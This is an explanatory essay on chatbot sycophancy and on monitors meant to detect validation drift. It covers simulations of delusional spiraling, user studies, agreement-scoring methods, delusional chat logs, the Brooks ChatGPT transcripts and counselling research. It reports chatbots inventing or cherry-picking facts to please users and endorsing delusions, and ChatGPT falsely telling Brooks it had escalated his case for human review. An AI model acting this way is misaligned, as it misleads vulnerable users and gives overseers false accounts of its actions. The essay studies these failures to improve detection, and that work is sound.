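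Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations, prompted by real cases in which users became convinced of delusions. The question has two possible answers, one true and one false, and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the answers, picking it at random in proportion to her current belief.
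2. The chatbot privately sees two facts. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An impartial chatbot reports one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever would most strengthen the user's belief in the answer she has just stated, even if that means inventing a fact. It has no fixed target answer, so any lasting delusion comes from the feedback between her statements and its replies.

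The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. At each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer. This outcome was very rare with an impartial chatbot, and the model's settings imply a rate below 0.8 per cent. It occurred in half the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. The rate was significantly above the impartial level even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled users, but less often than one that invented facts to please them.

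Chandra and colleagues then simulated a factual sycophant, which can report only true facts but chooses whichever of two suits the user better. It misled fewer users, but the rate still rose with the share of selective replies. When one reply in ten was selective, the rate was significantly higher than with only impartial replies.

In the model, when the user states the false answer, at least one of the chatbot's two true facts supports it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the true answer, she hears a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If she thinks the two answers equally likely, she hears a misleading fact 40 per cent of the time overall, the same as with an impartial chatbot. If she is already 90 per cent sure of the false answer, this rises to 59 per cent. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of it, the next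 fact is more likely to strengthen her error than to weaken it.

Given unlimited rounds, a chatbot that always selected facts this way would bring about 15 per cent of users to 99 per cent confidence in the false answer, compared with 0.8 per cent for an impartial chatbot. Most users would still end up certain of the truth, because most of the available facts support it. In this model, selecting true facts is therefore much less harmful than inventing false ones, but fact-checking each reply would never detect the harm.

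The researchers also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then revises her estimate of the rate along with her belief about the question. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever she has just said, she learns to discount its replies.

Informed users were misled far less often than naive ones. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that the chart of results for informed users goes up to only 1.5 per cent, compared with 60 for naive users. Even so, a chatbot that could invent facts misled informed users significantly more often than an impartial one did when between 10 and 50 per cent of its replies were sycophantic. From 60 per cent upwards, it misled them less often, because such frequent flattery is easy to notice.

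The factual sycophant misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect statistically. That is a bad sign for an alarm, because its software, like the informed user, would have to infer the selection from the replies alone.

### Twelve true facts

In this model, a fact that supports the false answer is 1.5 times as likely if that answer is correct as if it is wrong (3/5 ÷ 2/5), so it multiplies the user's odds by 1.5. Confidence of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. Starting from even odds, the user reaches 86 to 1 after eleven such facts and 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent, after twelve.

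These are twelve *net* facts, meaning facts that support the answer minus facts that oppose it. A user who stated the false answer in every round would reach twelve in 12 rounds with a chatbot that invented facts. With the factual sycophant, she would gain an average of 0.28 net facts per round (0.64 − 0.36) and need about 43 rounds.

The table follows a homeowner who hears twelve facts in a row in favour of rising damp when the gutter is to blame.

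| Fact | Confidence in rising damp | Belief change (relative entropy, bits) | Information gain (fall in entropy, bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% → 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 2nd | 60% → 69.2% | 0.026 | 0.080 |
| 4th | 77.1% → 83.5% | 0.018 | 0.129 |
| 6th | 88.4% → 91.9% | 0.010 | 0.114 |
| 8th | 94.5% → 96.2% | 0.005 | 0.078 |
| 10th | 97.5% → 98.3% | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| 12th | 98.9% → 99.2% | 0.001 | 0.025 |

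Her beliefs change less with each fact, because someone who is nearly certain can't become much more certain. Suppose software could read her beliefs and sounded an alarm when a reply changed them less than half as much as the first reply did. The alarm would sound at the fifth fact, when she was already 88 per cent sure of the wrong cause. With a threshold of a tenth, it would sound at the tenth fact, when she was 98 per cent sure.

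An alarm triggered by low belief change would also go off for users who were learning well, because low belief change shows only that the user has made up her mind, not whether she is right. If the damp really were rising damp, twelve honestly chosen facts would produce the same numbers.

Scoring one turn at a time also hides how far her belief has moved. The twelve changes add up to only 0.14 bits, but the relative entropy between her first belief and her last is 0.94 bits. If developers could estimate a user's beliefs, they would do better to compare each estimate with the first one than with the previous one.

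Information gain grows until the fourth fact, so the conversation seems increasingly productive as she becomes convinced of the error. Measures of the text, such as the embedding score from He and colleagues, wouldn't show a decline if the facts were different enough.

The proposed alarm would therefore miss this conversation. A better threshold or embedding model wouldn't help, because the replies do contain new, relevant and true content.

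### How people respond to one-sided facts

Experiments with people support the idea that the selection of facts matters more than praise. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 participants in three experiments talk to chatbots about political topics such as gun control. Hedrih (2026) describes the third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some of its 1,183 participants talked to a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them and gave facts, while others talked to one that agreed or disagreed without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for the rise in certainty and extremity, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased.

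*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether the information favoured the system and whether the tone was neutral or sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, while sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. People who already knew about the system were less affected by either, a protection the simulated users didn't have.

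*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most substantial evidence against the pessimistic predictions. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. If the chatbot's advice only reinforced their leanings, people leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

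The chatbot was sycophantic, in that an average of 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the gap between opposing users would widen. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

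When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77 per cent and the gap barely narrowed, though it did not widen. More sycophancy was therefore worse, as the two theoretical papers would predict, but replies with ordinary sycophancy could still contain useful information. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including several current in September 2026. All of them favoured the user's side, but 73.5 per cent did so less than the chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency had shown no upward trend since 2024.

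This is partly because 38 per cent of the considerations still went against the user. Advice can include objections, unlike a sequence such as 8-10-12, which contains nothing that could count against "going up by 2". Conlon and Schwardmann also argue that people who expect a slant can correct for it, so only an unexpected amount of slant misleads them. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less.

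These results make it implausible that an ordinary assistant's slant pushes most users toward certainty in whatever they first suggest. They don't rule out the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, because the conversations had about nine messages each, while the simulations ran for a hundred rounds, and few participants can have been deeply attached to their first leaning. Users could also improve on average even if a small minority were seriously harmed.

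### What the models leave out

Real people's views shift far less per fact than those of the simulated user, whose odds are multiplied by 1.5 each time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to change people's views on British policy issues. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and shifted agreement by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. After 37 facts in a row on one side, the simulated user would be more than 99.9999 per cent sure. Agreement with a policy isn't a probability, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was only 4.2 points less persuasive.

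The effects also fade. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The simulation doesn't model forgetting, so the simulated user would start each conversation where the last one ended.

The models also treat every fact as independent evidence. In a real wall, the tide mark and the salt deposits may both come from the same water, so someone who has heard about one should learn less from the other. Twelve facts about rising damp might be worth only four or five independent ones, and five would raise a careful reasoner's confidence from 50 to 88 per cent. A user who didn't notice the overlap would become more certain than the evidence justified, even if the assistant hadn't been selective about which facts it gave.

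Most importantly, the simulated user can't check anything, whereas the homeowner can fetch a ladder and look at the gutter. If what she sees is 130 times more likely when the gutter is to blame than when it isn't, it cancels the combined effect of all twelve facts and returns her to even odds. The danger is therefore greatest when users can't easily check the answer, or when the assistant persuades them that they don't need to.

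Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. These results make selective truth more worrying, even though the AI in the study was trying to persuade people rather than please them. Asking users whether they learned anything would not settle whether they did, and an alarm that counted claims would give high scores to the conversations most likely to change users' minds, in either direction.

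### Measuring one-sidedness

A monitor could check whether an assistant's facts are balanced as well as whether they are new. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for their 30 tasks, noted which decision each one favoured, and had a language model mark those the chatbot raised. The share that supported the user was a better predictor of how far people's choices converged than ratings of agreement were, and flattery was by far the weakest predictor.

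Developers would find this harder in open conversation, where nobody has prepared a list of considerations. A language model could draft one for each question, but a model that overlooked the gutter when advising the homeowner might also leave it off the list. The monitor would also have to track which side the user was on. In the simulation, the sign of selection was that the facts changed sides when the homeowner did, and a monitor can't detect that sign if the user never changes her mind.

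A judge asked to spot misleading replies directly is unlikely to be reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers labelled the tactics that people and language models used to steer someone toward a wrong answer. Agreement among both human and model judges was lowest for statements that were technically true but misleading.

An even balance isn't always right either. If eight of the ten known facts about the homeowner's wall point to the gutter, an assistant that gives her two facts for the gutter and two for rising damp misleads her.

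## Measuring agreement in long conversations

The other half of the alarm needs a score for how strongly each reply agrees with the user, and that score has to rise as validation drift sets in. Researchers have several ways to score agreement, but few have tracked it through a whole conversation. There is therefore much better evidence that chatbots agree a lot than that their agreement increases as a conversation goes on.

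### Four ways to score a reply

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) presents SYCON Bench, a benchmark that measures how quickly a model conforms under sustained pressure from a user (Turn of Flip) and how often it shifts its stance (Number of Flip).

A simpler method is to count phrases. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read transcripts and list phrases typical of certain behaviours. For example, "you make a valid point" was a sign that the AI agreed with the user, and "have you considered" that it was questioning her. Software then searched the transcripts for these phrases.

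In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for advice on behalf of people who had behaved badly. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply suggested that the person had done anything wrong, and counted the reply as sycophantic if it didn't.

The fourth method uses codes, which are written descriptions of particular behaviours. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) read chat logs and then wrote 28 codes, with examples of messages that do and don't fit. A Gemini model then scored each message from 0 to 10 against the codes, with a cutoff of 7 for most codes and 9 for the others.

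The table applies all four methods to invented replies to the homeowner, who keeps insisting that she has rising damp.

| Reply | Stance on her view | Agreement phrase? | Suggests she is wrong? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd check the gutter first." | Disagrees | No | Yes | None |
| "You make a valid point, but the gutter fits better." | Disagrees | Yes | Yes | Positive affirmation |
| "So it's definitely rising damp." | Agrees | No | No | Reflective summary |
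| "Getting a quote for a barrier is a great idea." | Agrees | No | No | Positive affirmation |

The assistant changes its stance once, at the third reply, so the Turn of Flip is 3 and the Number of Flip is 1. These values describe the conversation well only because the assistant began by disagreeing. If it had endorsed rising damp from its first reply, its Number of Flip would be zero, the same as for an assistant that never gave way. This limitation matters because, according to Jain and colleagues, earlier research found that models agree more often when the user states her opinion in the first message than when she pushes back after an answer.

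Flips are also easier to count in a benchmark, where the user presses one point, than in a real conversation, where she may offer a new opinion every few turns. SYCON Bench is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring real conversations. Across 17 models and three scenarios, Hong and colleagues found that alignment tuning (training a model to behave as people want) increased sycophancy, while larger models and those optimised for reasoning were less sycophantic. Having the model adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8 per cent in debates.

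The phrase count finds its only match in the second reply, which disagrees, and misses the echo in the third. The lists also include "it seems" and "this suggests" as signs that the AI is thinking independently, so "It seems your neighbour was right" would wrongly count as independent thought.

A model judge handles wording better. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of three people on 81.5 per cent of the 300 replies that Jain and colleagues checked. At that rate, a judge would mislabel about two replies in a ten-reply conversation. The question given to GPT-4o also works only when the user is known to be wrong.

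Running a judge on every turn is feasible. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.1 evaluates each user message and each reply, with the whole conversation so far as context. The 2025 system checks for signs that the user is forming a one-sided emotional bond, but an operator could ask the model about agreement instead.

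The codes separate kinds of agreement that the other methods combine. "Reflective summary" is close to an echo, though the code excludes summaries the user asked for and interpretations that add something new. "Positive affirmation" is broader and includes emotional reassurance even without praise. The Gemini model also received only the three messages before the one it was scoring, so it couldn't detect whether the chatbot was abandoning a position it had taken ten messages earlier, as a flip count would.

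### Whether agreement rises

Rani and colleagues had 67 people discuss news items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judge whether the items were real, in sessions two weeks apart over a month. By the phrase count, the chatbot's agreement with participants rose from 3.9 per cent in the first session to 6.6 per cent in the last. Its questioning of them fell from 36.0 to 25.7 per cent, though most of that fall had happened by the second session and the difference between the first and last sessions narrowly missed statistical significance.

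Some of the extra agreement could have been deserved, because the researchers had told the chatbot to correct people who were wrong and support those who were right. But participants' accuracy before they talked to it did not improve significantly, and by the last session it was 6.8 percentage points lower than at the start. A bigger problem is that the phrases for independent thinking also rose from 16.9 to 24.8 per cent of the chatbot's side of the conversation. The counts therefore suggest that the chatbot became both more agreeable and more independent. They also compare separate sessions, so they don't show what happens from one turn to the next.

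Jain and colleagues tested more directly whether a history with the user makes a model more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday text queries, each in one continuous conversation. The conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas from a Reddit forum, rewritten so that any of the students could plausibly have asked about them. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The forum's readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong in all ten.

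The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile, a short summary of the student that a model extracted from the conversation. The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic reply without context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate.

| Model | No context | Whole conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
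| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The result for GPT 5.1 shows that the increase isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout reversed the usual pattern, but its result is less reliable than the others because some contexts made it write gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 38 per cent of the students' conversations from its test. The large effects of memory profiles may come from the profile itself or from the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence agreement more than the user's history does. The researchers could not test commercial memory features, which may work differently.

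Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. The researchers also tested synthetic context, made by joining unrelated chats about facts and writing tasks until they were as long as a student's conversation. It raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the real conversations had about the same effect. A long conversation about formatting a bibliography could therefore make a model more agreeable when the user next asks for personal advice, and an alarm would have no earlier drift to detect.

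A second experiment concerned agreement that none of the four methods would easily catch. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Adding the conversation made no significant difference overall. But the explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to a student's views when the conversation had given the model a very accurate picture of the student's politics than when it had revealed nothing. These prompts contained no student opinion for the model to agree with. The model instead changed the slant of the information, much as a selective chatbot does when it chooses which true facts to mention.

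### When agreement starts high

The study by Jain and colleagues compared replies with and without context, so it can't show whether agreement climbs steadily or jumps after a few messages. Its figures do show that a rise could be hard to detect. If an alarm compared two blocks of ten replies from GPT 4.1 Mini, about 7.3 replies would be sycophantic in a block at the rate without context, and 8.9 in a block at the rate with a memory profile. Chance alone would typically move the first number by about 1.4 in either direction, so a single conversation would seldom provide clear evidence of the change.

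If the memory profile is already present when the user opens a new chat, agreement would be at 8.9 in the first block and could stay there. An alarm triggered by a rise in agreement would then never go off, even though the assistant was more sycophantic throughout the conversation than it would have been without the profile.

Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its reply with what it would have written without the history. For the homeowner, the software would ask the assistant her latest question again, without her earlier messages or memory profile, and check whether the answer was less agreeable. This would roughly double the computation for each reply it checked, and it would fail when the question made no sense without the earlier conversation. It would also miss any sycophancy the model shows to everyone, which made up most of GPT 4.1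 Mini's sycophancy.

### Nineteen delusional chat logs

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are closer to the conversations it is most important for an alarm to catch. They came from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the messages for which the researchers could identify the chatbot. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking. Nine discussed new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether AI was sentient.

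The paper's results section reports sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages, but its introduction gives the figure as more than 80 per cent. To check the labels, groups of three researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Their average agreement with one another was 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and the Gemini model's average agreement with their majority was 0.57. Agreement differed widely between codes.

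| Code | Share of chatbot messages | Gemini's labels that people confirmed | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.54 |
| Grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.17 |
| Reflective summary | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | 0.74 |

"Grand significance" means telling the user that she or her ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. If the confirmation rates in the table held across all the logs, the true shares would be about 54 per cent for positive affirmation and 12 per cent each for echoes and grand significance. These are rough estimates from very few messages, but they suggest that affirmation did appear in most replies, and that echoes and grand significance were much less common than the published figures.

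The researchers also had a code for chatbot messages that dismiss evidence against the user's preferred story, which comes closest to the stricter test of sycophancy that Li and colleagues proposed. This kind of agreement matters most to an alarm, but it was the hardest to label. The Gemini model found it in only 2.7 per cent of chatbot messages. When people checked 20 messages for it, the majority never found a case, and their agreement was no better than chance.

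Moore and colleagues don't report whether sycophancy rose during a conversation. Their average of just over 70 per cent could mean that the chatbots were equally sycophantic throughout, or that they went from 45 per cent at the start to nearly 100 per cent at the end. They did measure how much longer a conversation lasted after each kind of message. After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Grand significance was also among the seven codes with the strongest links to longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may prompt more of them.

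The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how often the same codes would appear in harmless chats. For example, a chatbot that says "great idea" in most of its replies to a cook would also score high on positive affirmation. The researchers warn that their codes describe these 19 users and should not be used to identify delusional conversations.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same users' logs to study how one message affects later ones. They measured whether each message endorsed a delusion, which is narrower than measuring agreement. In their statistical model, each endorsement makes further endorsements more likely, and the effect fades with each turn. They estimated this effect separately for the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each party on its own later messages.

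The user's effect on the chatbot was by far the strongest at first, but only about 22 per cent of it remained one chatbot turn later. The chatbot's effect on itself was weaker but lasted much longer, with 76 per cent remaining after one turn and 26 per cent after five, so it could build up. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot's own earlier endorsements had multiplied the odds of another endorsement by at least 7.4. The user's endorsements had an effect that large for only 3.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

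If agreement behaves the same way, it would rise sharply when the user states a belief and then stay high because the assistant keeps to what it has already said. An alarm that compared each reply with the previous few could detect the rise only briefly. Comparing each reply with the start of the conversation would work better, unless the rise came in the first exchange.

These estimates don't prove that the chatbots' earlier messages caused the later ones. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject will contain clusters of endorsements whether or not the chatbot tends to be consistent. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved causes could explain some of the pattern. An experiment that deliberately prolonged people's delusions would be unethical. Still, their model fit the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's effect on the user, which is some evidence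 that the chatbots didn't only reflect beliefs their users would have developed anyway.

### The Brooks transcripts

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian father who talked to ChatGPT for nearly a month in 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) reports that Brooks became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). They run to more than a million words.

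The proposed alarm would have gone off only if the amount of new content had fallen, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. Adler reports that ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

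Each of these subjects would have counted as new under both the embedding score and the running memory, and as relevant because Brooks was asking about them. A million words could include a lot of repetition between discoveries, which might have set off an alarm. But each new discovery would have raised the score again, and only a turn-by-turn calculation on the transcripts could show how long the repetitive stretches lasted.

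Brooks's case wasn't unusual in this respect. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot invented a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory" and developed it with the user. In another, according to the researchers' summary, the chatbot encouraged the user by echoing their statements, which is much closer to the pattern the alarm is designed to catch. Both patterns occur in delusional conversations, but an alarm that requires a drop in new content could detect only the second.

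Agreement was a much clearer signal. Adler later ran some of OpenAI's own safety classifiers (programs that label messages) on parts of the conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 per cent as affirming that he was unique. The sample doesn't show how early the agreement began. But once it had reached that level, it had little room to rise, so a rule based on increases would have had almost nothing to detect.

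A rule based on the level of agreement could have flagged the conversation if OpenAI had acted on it. Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time. The figures for Brooks also don't show how many ordinary conversations the same classifiers would flag, which an operator would need to know before relying on agreement alone.

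When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and a few hours later said it had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do either. The replies were new and relevant, and they matched Brooks's request, so a measure of new content would have scored them as progress.

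## Emotional support and other good conversations with little new content

The detector can also flag a conversation when nothing is wrong. In an invented example, a man whose wife died in March writes late at night that he still makes two cups of tea. The assistant answers, "Of course you do. You made her tea every morning for thirty years." He writes that he can't bring himself to move her coat from the hall, and the assistant says it makes sense to want it there a while longer. He says the evenings are the worst, and it says they must be very quiet now. After an hour he has learned nothing and the assistant has agreed with him in every reply, but it is hard to say what it should have done differently.

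The embedding measure ignores what the user has already said, so it can miss an assistant echoing the homeowner's diagnosis. Correcting this would make the false positive in the widower's conversation more likely. A sentence that reflects his words back to him, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 0.76 nats under the default settings. Adding his message to the record first, at full weight, cuts the score to 0.41.

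Pew Research Center found that 12 per cent of US teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for young adults at over 20 per cent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites two surveys that asked broader questions and found higher figures. In one, nearly a third of US teenagers reported talking to AI instead of people for "serious conversations". In the other, nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it.

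All these figures count people rather than conversations. They include someone who asks for comfort once a year and for recipes every day, so an operator would need its own logs to estimate the number of false alarms. If validation drift is rare, even a small share of supportive conversations could cause most of the alarms.

### Acknowledging a feeling

Psychotherapists use "validation" more narrowly than sycophancy researchers do. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) follows the psychologist Marsha Linehan in defining it as communicating that a person's responses make sense in their situation. "It makes sense that you're frightened of the operation" validates the fear, whereas "You're right, the surgeon is incompetent" endorses a belief and "Then you should cancel it" endorses a plan. Linehan's dialectical behaviour therapy combines validation with efforts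 to change behaviour, on the theory that people learn to manage their emotions more easily once those emotions are less intense.

Experimental evidence that dismissing a feeling does harm is stronger than evidence that acknowledging it helps. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments in which 307 students told a researcher about something that had made them intensely angry. Some heard replies such as "Of course you'd be angry about that", and others heard replies such as "Why would that make you so angry?" Positive emotions recovered among the students who heard validating replies but not among the others. Negative emotions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Comparing the two kinds of reply can't show whether the validating one helped or the dismissive one hurt.

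Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, added a control group that received no feedback. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three mental arithmetic tasks that were impossible to finish in time. After each task, most of the volunteers told the experimenter how they felt, while the control group typed their feelings into a form. The experimenter responded either with validating remarks like "lots of people have said that they felt that way" or with dismissive ones, such as telling them they shouldn't be so stressed. Volunteers who heard validating remarks did no better than the control group, but those who heard dismissive ones showed more physiological and psychological arousal on several measures.

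The study doesn't show that comfort is useless, because writing about their feelings may have helped the control group, and failing at arithmetic is very different from losing a wife. But it does show why the response to an alarm matters. One way to revive a stalled conversation is to have the assistant argue the best case against the user's view. With the widower, that could mean telling him he shouldn't still be making two cups of tea, which is close to the remarks that raised the volunteers' stress. Responding this way to a false alarm could therefore make a harmless conversation harmful.

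The effect of validation may also depend on the emotion. Kuo and colleagues had 126 students imagine being rejected, for example by a mother disappointed in their exam marks, and rate the intensity of 12 emotions. A computer then told them that either 90 per cent or only 10 per cent of others had reported similarly. Among students who found their emotions harder to manage, the 90 per cent message raised positive emotion more when they mainly felt shame or sadness, and less when they mainly felt fear. These comparisons rest on small groups, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. The percentages depended on the experimental condition and not on what other people had reported, so the study also shows that a reply can validate a genuine feeling with a false statement.

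### What crisis counsellors write

*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) also links the language of real counselling to its results, using 80,885 conversations from a text-message crisis service. The service asked people afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse, and got answers for 15,555 conversations. Of the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Many people described their problems in nearly identical terms, which made it possible to compare how the two groups responded to almost the same message.

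| Counsellors' replies | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Check understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Thank the person for getting in touch | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Include hedges such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Similarity to the person's message | 11.9% | 14.8% |
| Average length in tokens | 15.8 | 11.8 |

When counsellors check that they have understood someone, they avoid giving opinions or advice, so a measure of new content would usually give these checks a low score. The more successful counsellors wrote three times as many of these checks, but they also copied less of what the person had said. They got through the early stages of the conversation faster and spent longer discussing what the person could do to solve the problem.

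Lower similarity is too weak a signal to tell good support from an echo in individual conversations. Althoff and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would feel better from the first 80 per cent of the conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model that used hedges and checks of understanding scored 0.546, and adding similarity raised this to only 0.553. Using all the features of the counsellor's messages raised the score to 0.652, and adding the words of the person in crisis raised it to 0.708, the largest single improvement. A monitor that uses only the assistant's messages would therefore miss some of the best evidence.

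Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, measured whether counsellors' messages look back at what the person has said or push forward to a next step. The phrase "sounds frustrating" usually follows a description of a frustrating situation, but the replies to it vary widely. "Confided to anyone" can follow almost any message, but the replies tend to name a friend or relative. The software represents the messages before and after each phrase as vectors and calculates how widely each set is spread:

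orientation = spread of preceding messages − spread of replies

The value is negative for phrases that look back and positive for phrases that push the conversation forward. About two-thirds of the counsellors' phrases had negative values. Counsellors' messages tended to become more forward-looking as a conversation went on, as they are trained to do.

People were more likely to call a conversation helpful when the counsellor looked back more. Only 26 per cent answered the survey, and 89 per cent of those said the conversation had helped, so the unhappy group was small and possibly untypical. In the longest conversations, counsellors looked back less and pushed forward less, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of stalling. These are correlations, and a person who is harder to help may both prolong a conversation and change what the counsellor writes. The pattern still held when the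 researchers compared counsellors instead of conversations.

Orientation could help the alarm account for something that measures of new content miss. "Have you confided in anyone?" contains no new facts, but it can move a stuck conversation forward. The alarm could go off only when new content is low and the assistant has stopped asking questions like this. It would still flag the widower's conversation, because he isn't talking to reach a goal.

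Psychotherapy research doesn't provide a simpler rule. The systematic review *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* found eight studies that related what therapists said to patients' symptoms, and these studies reported both positive and negative correlations.

### Comfort that keeps a problem going

Sympathetic talk can also make people feel worse. One example is co-rumination, which means discussing personal problems excessively with someone else. According to *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, it includes going over the same problems, speculating about them, encouraging each other to keep talking and dwelling on bad feelings. Both people may still regard it as good support.

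Three psychologists at the University of Missouri-Columbia studied co-rumination in young people from middle childhood to mid-adolescence. For girls, it predicted closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and the closer friendships led to more co-rumination, according to Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007). For boys, co-rumination predicted only closer friendships.

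How people talk about their problems seems to matter more than how many people they tell. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with, and how they talked about them. Pupils who co-ruminated more with those classmates had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but pupils who confided in more classmates did not. The link doesn't show which came first, since anxious pupils may have more to go over.

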